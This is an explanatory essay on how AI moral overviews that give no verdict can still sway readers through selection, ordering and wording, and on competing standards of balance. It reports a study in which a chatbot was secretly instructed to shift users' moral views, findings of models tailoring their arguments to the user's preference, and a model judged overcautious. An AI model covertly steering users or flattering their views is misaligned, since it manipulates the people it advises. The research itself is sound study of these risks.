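# Hidden influence in neutral-looking AI moral overviews: selection, order and wording

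## What a moral overview is and how it can influence without a verdict

A moral overview is an answer to a moral question that sets out considerations on several sides and gives no verdict. A consideration is a reason that counts for or against an option, such as a promise, a risk of harm, or a burden on somebody else. Chatbots often answer in this form when a user asks whether to report a colleague or lend money to an unreliable brother, and hospital leaflets and school textbooks used it long before chatbots did. The reader still has to decide, but much of what she bases her decision on may come from the overview.

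A moral overview declares no position, but it can still leave the reader closer to one option than a different overview would have, even if nobody intended that. When a verdict recommends an option ("you should report him"), the reader can accept it, reject it or ask for the reasons. Readers can also discount open persuasion, such as a campaign leaflet or a barrister's closing speech, because they know it argues for one side. An overview gives them no declared position to discount. Whether its influence counts as manipulation depends partly on what the reader knows about that influence.

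### A father who wants to stay at home

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. He is 81, a widower, and has lived in the same house for forty years. His dementia is at a middle stage. He dresses himself and recognises his family, but he forgets his tablets, he has twice left a pan burning on the stove, and one winter night a neighbour found him in the street in his slippers. He said before the diagnosis that he wanted to stay in his house, and he still says so. The daughter is 52, works full time and lives twenty minutes away. She visits him every evening and sleeps badly. A paid carer comes on weekday mornings. A nearby care home has a free place, but its fees would use up his savings and then the value of the house.

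Nobody knows how well he understands the risks he runs, whether he would settle in the care home, or how long the current arrangement can last.

The stakeholders are the people whose interests the decision affects, chiefly the father and the daughter. The daughter's husband and teenage son see little of her. Her brother lives abroad, opposes the move and expects to inherit half the house. The carer would lose the work, and the neighbour would no longer have to watch the street at night.

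### Selection, ordering and wording

An overview written for this woman can influence her through its selection, ordering and wording. Selection is what the overview mentions and leaves out, such as whether it includes the brother. Ordering is the sequence of the considerations, such as whether the father's wish comes before or after the burning pan. Wording is the language that describes each consideration. The overview could describe the same event as "putting him in a home" or "moving him into residential care."

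Researchers call the effects of presentation on judgment framing effects, but they have never agreed on what a frame is. Druckman (2001) complained that the terms "typically evade precise and consistent definition" and collected competing definitions, including one that describes frames as "principles of selection, emphasis, and presentation". The most useful distinction for a moral overview is between equivalence framing and emphasis framing.

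Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. The reference article *Equivalence and emphasis frames* counts changes of unit as equivalence framing. For example, a politician can say that 100 families lost their homes each day last year, or that 36,500 did over the whole year. In the care-home case, if one in ten people in the father's condition has a serious fall within a year, an overview could equally report that nine in ten do not.

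Emphasis framing makes some considerations more prominent than others, so it changes an overview's content as well as its wording. One overview spends a paragraph on the daughter's exhaustion and a line on the father's attachment to his house, and another does the reverse. Prominence can come from length, position or a strong adjective, so emphasis framing can work through selection, order and wording at once.

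The distinction matters because the two kinds of framing are open to different objections. If readers of "one in ten" and readers of "nine in ten" reach different judgments, information cannot explain the difference, since anyone can work out either figure from the other. But a reader who changes her mind after a paragraph on the daughter's exhaustion may have learned a good reason she had overlooked. To object to that paragraph, a critic has to argue that it deserved less space or that something else deserved more, which requires a standard of balance.

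In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2014) point out that people choose in an environment whose features, noticed and unnoticed, can influence their decisions. They call the person who creates that environment a choice architect. Choice architecture is the way options and information are arranged for a person who has to choose. Thaler and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined director of school cafeterias, who finds that children are more likely to eat the food at the beginning or end of the line than the food in the middle. The director must put the food in some order, and the writer of an overview must do the same with its contents, which is one reason for the claim that no overview is neutral.

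### A working test of influence

None of this shows that a given overview influences anyone's judgment. A working test of influence is whether two overviews that a fair reader would accept as neutral lead comparable readers to different judgments.

To apply the test, researchers write two overviews of the daughter's question, A and B, and ask people with no stake in the matter whether each seems neutral when read on its own. If both pass, the researchers randomly assign new readers to A or B and ask them whether the father should move. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is the share of A's readers who favour the move and *p*<sub>B</sub> the share of B's readers, the influence is the difference *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>. If readers answer on a scale, the influence is the difference between the two groups' average answers. Researchers often divide that difference by the standard deviation, a measure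 of how widely the answers spread, and call the result the effect size *d*. Because readers were assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the texts.

We can apply the test without knowing whether the father really ought to move or proving that the writer meant to influence the reader. The test excludes open persuasion, where the reader sees the slant, because both texts must pass as neutral.

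Comparing A with B also does not show which overview shifted readers' judgments. For that, a third group has to judge the case without any overview. Finding no difference does not show that either text is neutral, since both may push readers the same way, for example by leaving out the brother.

### How far explicit AI advice moves people

A gap of five percentage points between the readers of A and the readers of B is hard to interpret without a comparison. Experiments on explicit AI moral advice provide one. They tested verdicts and one-sided arguments, and none tested an overview, but they show how far people shift when the influence is obvious.

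For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three of each kind and showed each subject one of the six with a trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers told some subjects that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a human moral advisor.

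The researchers recruited 1,851 people in the United States and analysed responses from the 767 who could afterwards identify both their advisor and the direction of the advice. The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority judgment. Naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference. These results call for some caution because they describe only the 41 per cent who read attentively enough to pass both checks, and people who skim may be influenced less.

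Subjects' beliefs about their own judgments matter more for hidden influence. When the researchers asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80 per cent said yes, but only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have. Yet the judgments that subjects thought they would have made on their own still leaned towards whichever advice they had read. The working test therefore compares groups of readers instead of asking readers whether the text swayed them.

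Krügel and colleagues had no group that judged without advice, so they could not tell whether the advice for the sacrifice, the advice against it or both had changed people's judgments. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added such a group in Japan. Without advice, 50.5 per cent of 111 respondents approved of the sacrifice in the switch dilemma and 22.5 per cent in the bridge dilemma. Another 1,814 participants were divided among these dilemmas and two non-moral tasks. Advice from ChatGPT or an expert shifted their answers in the switch dilemma but had no significant effect in the bridge dilemma. The no-advice group answered in an earlier survey and completed all four tasks, so the comparison is less controlled than a single randomised experiment. Still, it is evidence against treating the reversed majority that Krügel and colleagues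 reported in 2023 as typical. Advice may have less influence when people recoil from an act.

The German-Danish team then tested, with 1,269 subjects, whether the reasons in the advice mattered. *Justification optional*, the 2026 version of the 2025 preprint *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, reports that the advice moved judgments whether or not an argument came with it. ChatGPT had about the same influence as a human moral advisor. Subjects rated the argued advice as more plausible but did not follow it more often. The researchers suspect that advice of any kind offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

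Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave British participants everyday dilemmas, which are closer than trolley problems to a decision about a father's care. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would fetch $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

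In their first study, with 189 participants, judgments were about 13 points closer to the selfish end after four sentences of GPT-4o's advice for the selfish option than after four sentences for the altruistic option. Some participants believed that a philosopher with a doctorate had written the advice. They rated him as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the supposed author had no detectable effect on their judgments.

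The second study had 490 participants, who judged a dilemma, chatted with an "AdviceAI", read its advice on the dilemma and judged again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give some participants useless answers during the chat. These participants thought much less of the chatbot, but its advice changed their judgments about as much as it changed the others'. Among those who had chatted with the competent version, selfish advice shifted judgments by about 18 points towards the selfish end, and altruistic advice shifted them by about 6 points the other way. The paper also gives an average change of 18.5 points, but that figure counts changes in either direction and so overstates the effect of the advice.

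The third study gave 663 participants only selfish advice, backed by sensible reasons, by absurd ones (the laptop might become sentient and feel underpriced), or by nothing beyond a neutral restatement of the dilemma. Advice with sensible reasons and advice with none worked equally well, together moving the average from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale from −50 to 50, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Absurd reasons backfired by about 7 points, which the researchers had not predicted. They conclude that people defer to a recommendation once it "seems good enough". The sample may have been too small to detect a small advantage for good reasons, though the trolley result also points to no difference.

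If people follow the recommendation and hardly weigh the reasons, an overview, which contains only reasons, should influence them less than a verdict. But readers may also infer a recommendation that isn't there from the consideration that comes last or takes up the most space, in which case the overview would act as a weak verdict. These experiments can't show how overviews affect readers, because the advice in them always took a side.

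People usually give the advice of others a weight of only 20 to 30 per cent, according to earlier research cited in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), so someone who estimates 100 and hears 200 settles at 120 to 130. Wolff's dissertation of four studies found that people who had already made a moral decision became substantially less likely to keep to it when advice opposed it, and that AI and human advice had comparable effects. The daughter, too, probably leans one way before she types her question.

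Longer conversations can have lasting effects. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that argued from duty-based ethics, which holds that morality means following universal rules, and one that argued from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act produces the most well-being overall. The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone and a week later discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots. Afterwards the two groups differed by a *d* of 0.90 in their inclination towards duty and 0.98 in their inclination towards overall well-being. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. The groups had started level, and each chatbot raised only the inclination that matched its own principles, with no significant change in the other. Each gap therefore comes mainly from the effect of one chatbot.

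Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closest to testing hidden influence. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate immoral acts on a 9-point scale and talk to a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for lower ratings where theirs were high and higher ratings where theirs were low. A control chatbot kept to non-moral topics. Low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 on average and high ones fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and both shifts were still present two weeks later. Part of this could be the ordinary drift of extreme ratings back towards the middle, which the control condition could hardly reveal because its ratings started near the middle, at about 5.4. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out such drift. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, from which the researchers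 infer that the persuasion went unnoticed. This evidence is indirect, because people can find two chatbots equally convincing and still notice that one is trying to change their views.

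## Choosing the standard of balance

The working test can show that two overviews lead readers to different judgments, but not which one is slanted. To decide that, a critic needs a standard of balance, that is, an account of what a fair overview would contain and how much room it would give each part.

The main candidates are equal numbers for each side, a list from experts, the expectations of the public, the full range of reasonable positions, and the reader's own values. People who apply different ones can disagree about the same text. Suppose a chatbot gives this overview to the woman whose father has dementia:

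> Moving your father into residential care would protect him from the dangers he now faces at home, such as the burning pan and the night in the street. Staff would give him his tablets and keep him company. You would recover your evenings and your sleep. On the other side, he has long said that he wants to stay in his house, and his wishes still count. After forty years he knows every room, and a new place could confuse him. The fees would use up his savings and then the value of the house.

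### Equal numbers for each side

Anyone can check an overview's balance by counting. This one passes because it has three reasons for the move and three against it, in nearly the same number of words. Counting doesn't require a view on what the daughter should do, so people who disagree about everything else in the case could still agree on the result. Equal treatment also has a moral justification. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, defend neutrality as a goal partly because it leaves people free to decide for themselves and partly because it is hard to know which viewpoint is best.

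But the count depends on how the writer divides up the reasons. The burning pan and the night in the street share a sentence above, and so do the tablets and the company. A writer who gave each its own sentence would have five reasons for the move and three against it, without telling the daughter anything new. The count also depends on how many sides the writer recognises. The daughter could keep her father at home and pay for a night carer, and the overview gives her no reason for or against that.

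The worst failure is false balance, which means giving positions equal standing when their support is unequal. Fisher and colleagues warn that such "both-sidesism" can mislead users about how legitimate a position is. A writer with four good reasons on one side and one on the other can list equal numbers only by dropping good reasons or adding bad ones. On some questions, such as whether slavery should be legal, it is a mistake to list reasons for both sides at all.

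*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes one remedy, which is to state how much support or certainty each answer has, but notes that the language models of the time struggled to do so. This also requires deciding what counts as support, which could mean evidence or popularity.

### Experts and the public

A reference list is a list of considerations that people draw up independently of the model, so that they can check an overview's coverage against it. For the care-home question, a geriatrician, a social worker and a lawyer might write one together, since they have watched many families make this decision and know what relatives tend to overlook. They would probably include whether the father can still legally decide for himself, whether a carer could come at night, and whether he could try the home for a month before anyone sells the house. The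 overview mentions none of these, so it fails by their standard despite its perfect score on numbers.

A priest, a care-home manager and a disability rights campaigner would each write a different list. Medical experts can estimate how often people in the father's condition fall, but they are not trained to judge how much a fall should count against a wish to stay at home. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that expert panels are hard to scale. People ask chatbots too many different moral questions for a panel to prepare a list for each.

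Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, faced a version of this problem when collecting everyday ethical questions to which religion might be relevant. They used a language model to pick these questions out of real chat transcripts, and saw that any topic the model failed to connect with religion would be missing from the collection. So they asked partner organisations for more questions that bore on their faith traditions. The questions from Judaism included some about dress codes at work and whom to marry. A reference list can be distorted in the same way, because topics its compilers overlook will be missing from the list as well as from the overview.

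Wingate and colleagues judged how much religion a good answer should contain by comparing chatbots' answers with the expectations of Americans in a survey. This approach is appealing because ordinary people have to live with decisions like the daughter's, and a survey lets the public set the standard instead of the professions or the researchers.

Basing the standard on what survey respondents expect also makes it depend on who answers the survey. More religious respondents expected more religion, so a more devout sample would have required more religious content from the same chatbots. Respondents also tended to expect some religious content in an answer to "How old is the universe?", and the researchers present a plain reply of about 13.8 billion years as a case of religion left out. That is a strange result, since the reply was correct and complete. People can also expect to hear an argument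 without thinking that an overview ought to include it.

Relying on majority expectations can also leave out much of what people care about. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons that language models and human commenters gave when judging 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Nine of the ten most frequent values were the same for both groups, but the top ten made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions of values and only 35.2 per cent of the commenters'. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of the commenters'. A model that keeps to the most common values can therefore match the public's favourites and still miss most of the reasons people give.

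Reddit commenters are not a representative sample of the public, and judging a stranger's conduct is a different task from writing an overview. Still, another result from Russo and colleagues is relevant to majority rule. Where commenters nearly all agreed, the models' verdicts split much as theirs did, but people rarely need a moral overview for a question that everyone answers the same way. Where commenters divided about evenly, the share of the GPT models' verdicts that approved of the conduct differed from the commenters' share by about 34 percentage points, and these models often settled on a single answer.

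A stricter version of the public standard would give each position room in proportion to its share of supporters. Sorensen and colleagues discuss a related idea, a model that gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. They point out that common opinions would then dominate even when harmful, and that it is unclear which population a general chatbot should match. For the daughter, the population could be her town, her country or everyone who uses the chatbot, and these groups may think differently about what children owe their parents.

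Nobody has surveyed the public about the care-home overview. It would probably pass, because most people would think first of safety, the father's wishes and money. It would fail if many respondents expected it to mention a child's duty to a parent.

### The full range of reasonable positions

Sorensen and colleagues tried to define a standard that draws on both evidence and public support. They borrowed the term "Overton window" from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the general public finds acceptable at a given time. In their definition, an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They call an answer correct, rather than merely reasonable, if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people accept it. A developer may add further restrictions,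 such as for safety reasons.

If *W*(*x*) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question *x*, and *M*(*x*) is what a model gives in reply, the model meets the standard when

*M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*).

Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism. A reply fails if it leaves out a reasonable answer or includes an unreasonable one. A single text can satisfy the definition by including all the reasonable answers.

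This standard handles several cases that the other standards get wrong. It does not require exactly two sides, a minority view can qualify without majority support, and a crank's view is not included just to provide a counterweight. The overview of the daughter's question fails this standard. Its biggest gap is that it considers only moving her father now or leaving things as they are, when many sensible people would keep him at home with more paid help or take him into the daughter's house.

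Sorensen and colleagues defined their standard for answers, however, and an overview consists of considerations. A writer could mention all four options but give only one weak reason for each of three of them. That overview would contain every reasonable answer and still push the daughter towards the fourth. A standard of balance based on the range of positions therefore also needs a requirement about the strength of the arguments.

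The harder question is who decides what is reasonable. Fisher and colleagues note that the philosopher John Rawls, whose work popularised the idea of reasonable disagreement, intentionally left the word vague. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support, but whoever sets that level decides which views are left out. If one in twenty people thinks that a daughter must give up her job to care for her father, that view passes a threshold of 3 per cent but not one of 10 per cent. A low threshold also has a drawback, because Fisher and colleagues warn that replies that try to cover everything become verbose and can overload the reader.

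*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises the objection that the boundaries of the window are hard to fix, because it is unclear what counts as reasonable "and for whom". It also proposes tying each view to a social role instead of presenting a set of anonymous alternatives. The care-home overview could then attribute the worry about fees to the brother, who expects to inherit, and the worry about fire to the neighbour. This would help readers decide how much weight to give each concern, though the writer would still have to choose the roles.

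*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give pluralistic replies. An earlier method combined a general model with several models of particular communities and needed another model to merge their outputs. The newer method is simpler to run, but outsiders will find it harder to see which communities the developer included, because there is no longer a separate model for each.

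### The reader's own values

The daughter might object that she has to make the decision, and that she wants to know what follows from the things she cares about, not to read a survey of opinion. On this view, a balanced overview gives each consideration the weight its reader would give it on reflection. Sorensen and colleagues describe models that can adopt a given value or school of thought on request, and Fisher and colleagues describe a chatbot that mirrors its user's outlook. Fisher and colleagues call this reflective neutrality, after the therapist's practice of repeating a patient's thought to stay neutral. They contrast it with uniform neutrality, under which the chatbot gives everyone the same reply.

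By this standard, how balanced the care-home overview is depends on the reader. A daughter who cares most about her father's independence may think it gives his wishes too little space. For a daughter whose religion teaches that children should look after their parents themselves, it omits the consideration that matters most. A daughter who worries most about a fire might find half of it irrelevant.

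Reflective neutrality respects the reader's authority over her own decision better than any other standard, but it can also keep her from questioning her first opinion. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their views, and warn that a system that mirrors those views may expose users to fewer opposing ones. They credit reflective neutrality with usefulness, clarity and user control, but fault it on safety and fairness. An exhausted daughter who asks her question after a bad night may reveal that she wants to be told the move is right, and an overview that mirrored her mood would tell her so.

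Part of this problem comes from confusing a person's values with the answer she already favours. A chatbot can take seriously that she values her father's independence and still tell her that a serious fall might end it sooner than a move would. But it cannot always tell her values from her favoured answer. If it guesses her values from her age, country or religion, it risks the stereotyping that Sorensen and colleagues warn about, where a model treats a broad group as having one outlook.

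### Whether any overview can be neutral

Some people conclude from the problems with standards that neutrality is impossible. The simplest argument is that, as Wingate and colleagues put it, "all answers are finite, and must omit something". A complete overview of the father's case would have to cover the carer's wages, the neighbour's sleep, the cost of care to the taxpayer and so on without end. Every writer therefore has to choose what to include, and that requires some view of what matters.

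Fisher and colleagues make further arguments about political neutrality, most of which also apply to moral questions. Moderation is itself a position, so the middle of a dispute is not neutral. In the father's case, the compromise of more help at home has its own drawbacks and opponents. Refusing to take a position favours whichever side is already stronger. Here that is the present arrangement, because the father stays in his house if a balanced overview leads his daughter to put off the decision. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance. Neutrality also can't be fully verified, because a text's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

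They also give technical reasons. Developers train models on text and ratings from people, and both can be biased. Models also produce their replies partly by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply. That matters for the daughter, who will probably read only one.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, measured how favourably models described political figures in texts that looked neutral. They asked 19 models to tell them about each of 3,991 figures, in up to six languages, without hinting that they were looking for opinions. Then, in a new conversation, they asked the same model how the writer of the description probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. American models replying in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese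 human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models replying in Chinese did. The Chinese models were, with some exceptions, more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among American companies' models, Google's were more favourable than xAI's to figures who stood for progressive causes.

Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences could come from the ratings rather than the texts. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. But the result is close to what the working test is meant to detect, since ordinary factual requests produced descriptions with different leanings. Buyl and colleagues decline to say which models are biased. They think neutrality varies with culture and ideology, so they measure how far models differ from one another, not how far each departs from a supposed neutral point. They also distrust laws that would force models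 to be neutral, because whoever defines neutrality could abuse that power. They would rather see developers disclose the choices that shape a model's outlook.

The impossibility argument does not show that all overviews are equally far from neutral. Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Every overview omits something, but leaving out the father's wish to stay at home would be worse than leaving out the neighbour.

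This reply has a difficulty, because Fisher and colleagues speak of approximating neutrality, and it is not obvious what one can approximate if no neutral point exists. Their methods also conflict, since a chatbot cannot both mirror each user and treat all users alike. Degrees of neutrality make better sense as a comparison between two texts under a stated standard. Sometimes the choice of standard hardly matters. If the care-home overview left out the father's wish, it would give unequal numbers of reasons for the two sides, and experts and the public would surely notice the gap. The case for keeping him at home would lose its strongest reason, which almost any daughter would want to hear. When every standard ranks one overview below another, a critic can call it worse without first settling which standard is right.

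The missing night carer is different, because the overview passes if balance is judged by numbers and fails if it is judged by the experts' list. A critic who calls the overview slanted therefore has to say which standard she is using and defend it. The impossibility argument does have force here, because no neutral procedure will choose the standard for her.

### What AI companies require of their own models

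The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". On moral questions, the assistant should generally present context, including laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights such as genocide and slavery, which it should clearly call wrong. Where there are several perspectives, it should present the strongest arguments for each position and give the positions attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

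In effect, OpenAI starts from the range of reasonable positions and divides the space among them by public support and expert evidence, not equally. Readers can ask for their own values to be taken into account, since OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. Public support and evidence can conflict, because a moral view can be popular but poorly supported, or the reverse. For factual questions, OpenAI resolves this conflict in favour of scientific support. For moral questions, it does not explain what would count as evidence.

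OpenAI's ban on steering forbids selective emphasis as a means of pursuing an agenda, so it doesn't cover a model that leaves out the night carer without pursuing one. The effect on the daughter is the same either way, and it is hard to establish whether a model had an agenda.

It is also unclear which rule would cover her question. OpenAI's example of a moral question is whether euthanasia should be legal, a matter of public policy. Its closest example to a private dilemma is a user who asks whether to break up with a partner. The approved reply tells the user that only they can decide and suggests thinking back to when things started to change. That avoids a verdict but directs attention to what went wrong rather than to what is still good. If the euthanasia rule applied to the care-home question, the overview would fall short, since it mentions no law, social norm or cultural perspective.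 OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the rules on balance in the Model Spec update of 18 August 2026, though they mention a few small changes without describing them.

OpenAI has also tested its models for political bias. According to the press report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, it never defined bias, but it looked for replies in which ChatGPT acted as if it had political opinions of its own, amplified a user's emotional language or covered only one side of a contested topic. A moral overview gives no opinions, so it passes the check on opinions almost by definition. The check on emotional language works against mirroring the reader. Only the check on coverage could catch an overview that omits the night carer, and the tester would need to know beforehand what full coverage includes.

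Fisher and colleagues put political and other questions to four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and sorted the replies by type. GPT-4o presented several reasonable viewpoints in 99.3 per cent of its replies to questions of political opinion. The researchers wanted direct answers to 48 statements they had based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, and GPT-4o gave one 64.6 per cent of the time. Claude presented several viewpoints on 68.8 per cent of these statements and avoided the question on 16.7 per cent.

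The researchers considered Claude's replies too cautious. Under the rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, some of them would count as false balance, although the declaration also includes rights, such as paid holidays, on which reasonable people disagree. The test also has limits. GPT-4o sorted the replies, and human checkers agreed with it on only 75 per cent of a small sample. More important for overviews, the researchers recorded whether a reply presented several viewpoints but not whether it treated them fairly.

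These results suggest that Anthropic's model in effect used the range of reasonable positions as its standard of balance, and applied it even to questions where the testers saw only one acceptable answer. Newer models have since replaced both. Fisher and colleagues also mention that Anthropic used system prompts, standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, to make its models avoid subjective political questions.

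Anthropic now publishes a constitution for Claude, which serves a similar purpose to the Model Spec. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in either document. They infer that the models' limited coverage of religion was probably not a deliberate policy, and suggest that developers adopt an explicit one they can defend. Until then, whether the daughter's overview mentions a religious duty to care for her father will depend largely on tendencies the model acquired in training.

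## Restating the question and its options

The care-home overview left out the night carer partly because its writer took the daughter to be asking whether her father should move. Every consideration then had to count for or against the move, and a night carer did neither. Restating the question can influence the reader in this way before the overview lists any considerations.

The daughter could have typed her question in several ways:

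> Should I finally put Dad in a home? I can't go on like this.

> Should my father move into residential care?

> Where should my father live over the next year, and who should look after him?

A chatbot can adopt the user's version of the question or write its own. Either way, it chooses whether to keep the slant in the user's wording and whether to add options to a yes-or-no question. It usually presents one option as the status quo. If it searches the web, the pages it finds can also shape the question.

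Most experiments on these choices measured a model's judgment and involved no readers. Researchers changed how they presented a dilemma to the model and checked whether its verdict changed. A rewording that changes the verdict may also change the reasons the model would give in an overview. But the model could list the same reasons and reach the opposite verdict, and then the daughter would read the same overview.

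### The slant in the user's wording

The first version of the question includes the fact that the daughter is worn out, but it also uses the loaded phrase "put Dad in a home", and the word "finally" hints at the answer she wants. A chatbot that repeats all of this starts out favoring the move, but if it removes all of it, it also leaves out her exhaustion, which is a real consideration.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how far such features sway models. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One model rewrote each post in eleven ways intended to preserve the underlying conflict, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewritten posts agreed that all of them did. Four other models, all from 2024 or 2025, then judged who was at fault. The researchers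 counted a flip whenever a verdict differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post.

| Change to the post | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | Adding a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cues | Adding "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Retelling the story in the third person | 24.3% |

Over three runs on the unchanged posts, the models' verdicts were inconsistent on 4 to 13 per cent of posts, depending on the model. The surface edits therefore had no effect beyond this inconsistency. The persuasion cues changed few verdicts, but some of them pushed verdicts in a consistent direction. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. The most effective cue meant to clear the narrator was a remark that the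 other person had "done this kind of thing before", a form of victim framing.

Self-positioning, where narrators comment on their own conduct, could backfire. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when the post ended with a question, but three blamed him when it was rewritten to end with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". In explaining their verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic" and Qwen2.5 called him "judgmental and unsupportive". Across all the posts, such self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

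Some of these flips may be reasonable, since a remark about someone's past behaviour is evidence about the case. The flips that followed a change in point of view are harder to defend because the events stay the same. However, the rewriting also removed the forum's slang, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a change of narrator can alter how close or responsible the people seem. Still, the result counts against trying to remove the daughter's slant by having a chatbot restate her question impersonally, as whether an adult child should move a parent into care. Shifting to the third person flipped more verdicts than any other change tested.

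In a further test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models 1,200 texts with no instructions, which is closer to how the daughter would use a chatbot. The models blamed the narrator alone 38.2 per cent of the time when they had to give a verdict first, and 9.2 per cent of the time when they simply replied. The free replies tended towards reassurance and practical advice. Another model sorted these replies into categories, and two people who sorted a sample agreed with each other on only 66.1 per cent of it, or 88.7 per cent when they judged only whether the narrator bore any blame. Sorting errors could explain part of the fall, but probably not most of it. The result suggests that a free-form reply, such as an overview, will be kinder than a formal verdict to the person who asked. The father would not benefit, because he did not ask the question.

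The daughter might also state her view outright. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, a study led from Google DeepMind, scripted the user's side of 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas, half of them everyday human decisions and half decisions that an AI system might face. Each dilemma came with one reason for an action and one against. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In some conversations the researchers fixed the model's first reply as "Well, what do you think you should do?", and the simulated user answered that they should, or should not, take the action. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the final advice of all four models, including its own, from −1 (firmly against the action) to 1 (firmly in favour).

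The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro shifted towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale. Claude showed no significant shift. A relevant new fact, such as a sudden time limit, had a much larger effect, moving the average advice on everyday dilemmas by as much as 0.66 points. The shifts towards the user's view also varied widely between dilemmas, with the advice on some moving by as much as 1.5 points, or three-quarters of the scale.

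An overview gives no verdict, so the effect on the models' reasons matters more here. Tennant and colleagues had a model flag language that justified the user's preferred view. Such language appeared more often when the user had stated a view, and most often in the reply immediately after. The researchers call this moral deliberative sycophancy, meaning that the model tailors its justifications, as well as its conclusion, to the user.

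One of their sample conversations shows this in a text with two sides. The user wants to buy cheap supplies for a charity event from a shop whose goods come from sweatshops. Gemini 3.1 Pro gives arguments for and against, but puts the first set under "Why your choice makes sense" and the second under "The Counter-Perspective". The reply ends by leaning towards the purchase, so it is not quite a moral overview. Without that ending, the arguments would look fairly balanced to anyone who skipped the headings. An overview for the daughter could likewise have a section on why moving him makes sense, followed by one on "other things to consider". A single example can't show how often models do this.

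Tennant and colleagues accept that a model should understand the user's preferences, but expect it to offer the best arguments available whichever answer the user favours. The chatbot can therefore mention that she leans towards the move, but her preference should not decide which option gets the better arguments.

She might also tell her story over several messages, describing the burning pan first and remembering her father's wishes later. Tennant and colleagues gave the models the two reasons in one message or one at a time. Swapping the order of the reasons reversed the advice for or against the action in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, and switching between one message and two reversed it in 10 to 24 per cent. The advice tended to favour the reason that came last, though the average effect of order was significant only when the reasons arrived in separate messages.

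The researchers used a single random seed for each model, so some of these flips may be ordinary inconsistency like that on the unchanged Reddit posts. But inconsistency alone would not produce a steady lean towards the last reason. Human readers of a finished overview may or may not lean the same way. The chatbot's restatement could reflect the daughter's latest message more than her whole account.

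### Yes-or-no questions and wider lists of options

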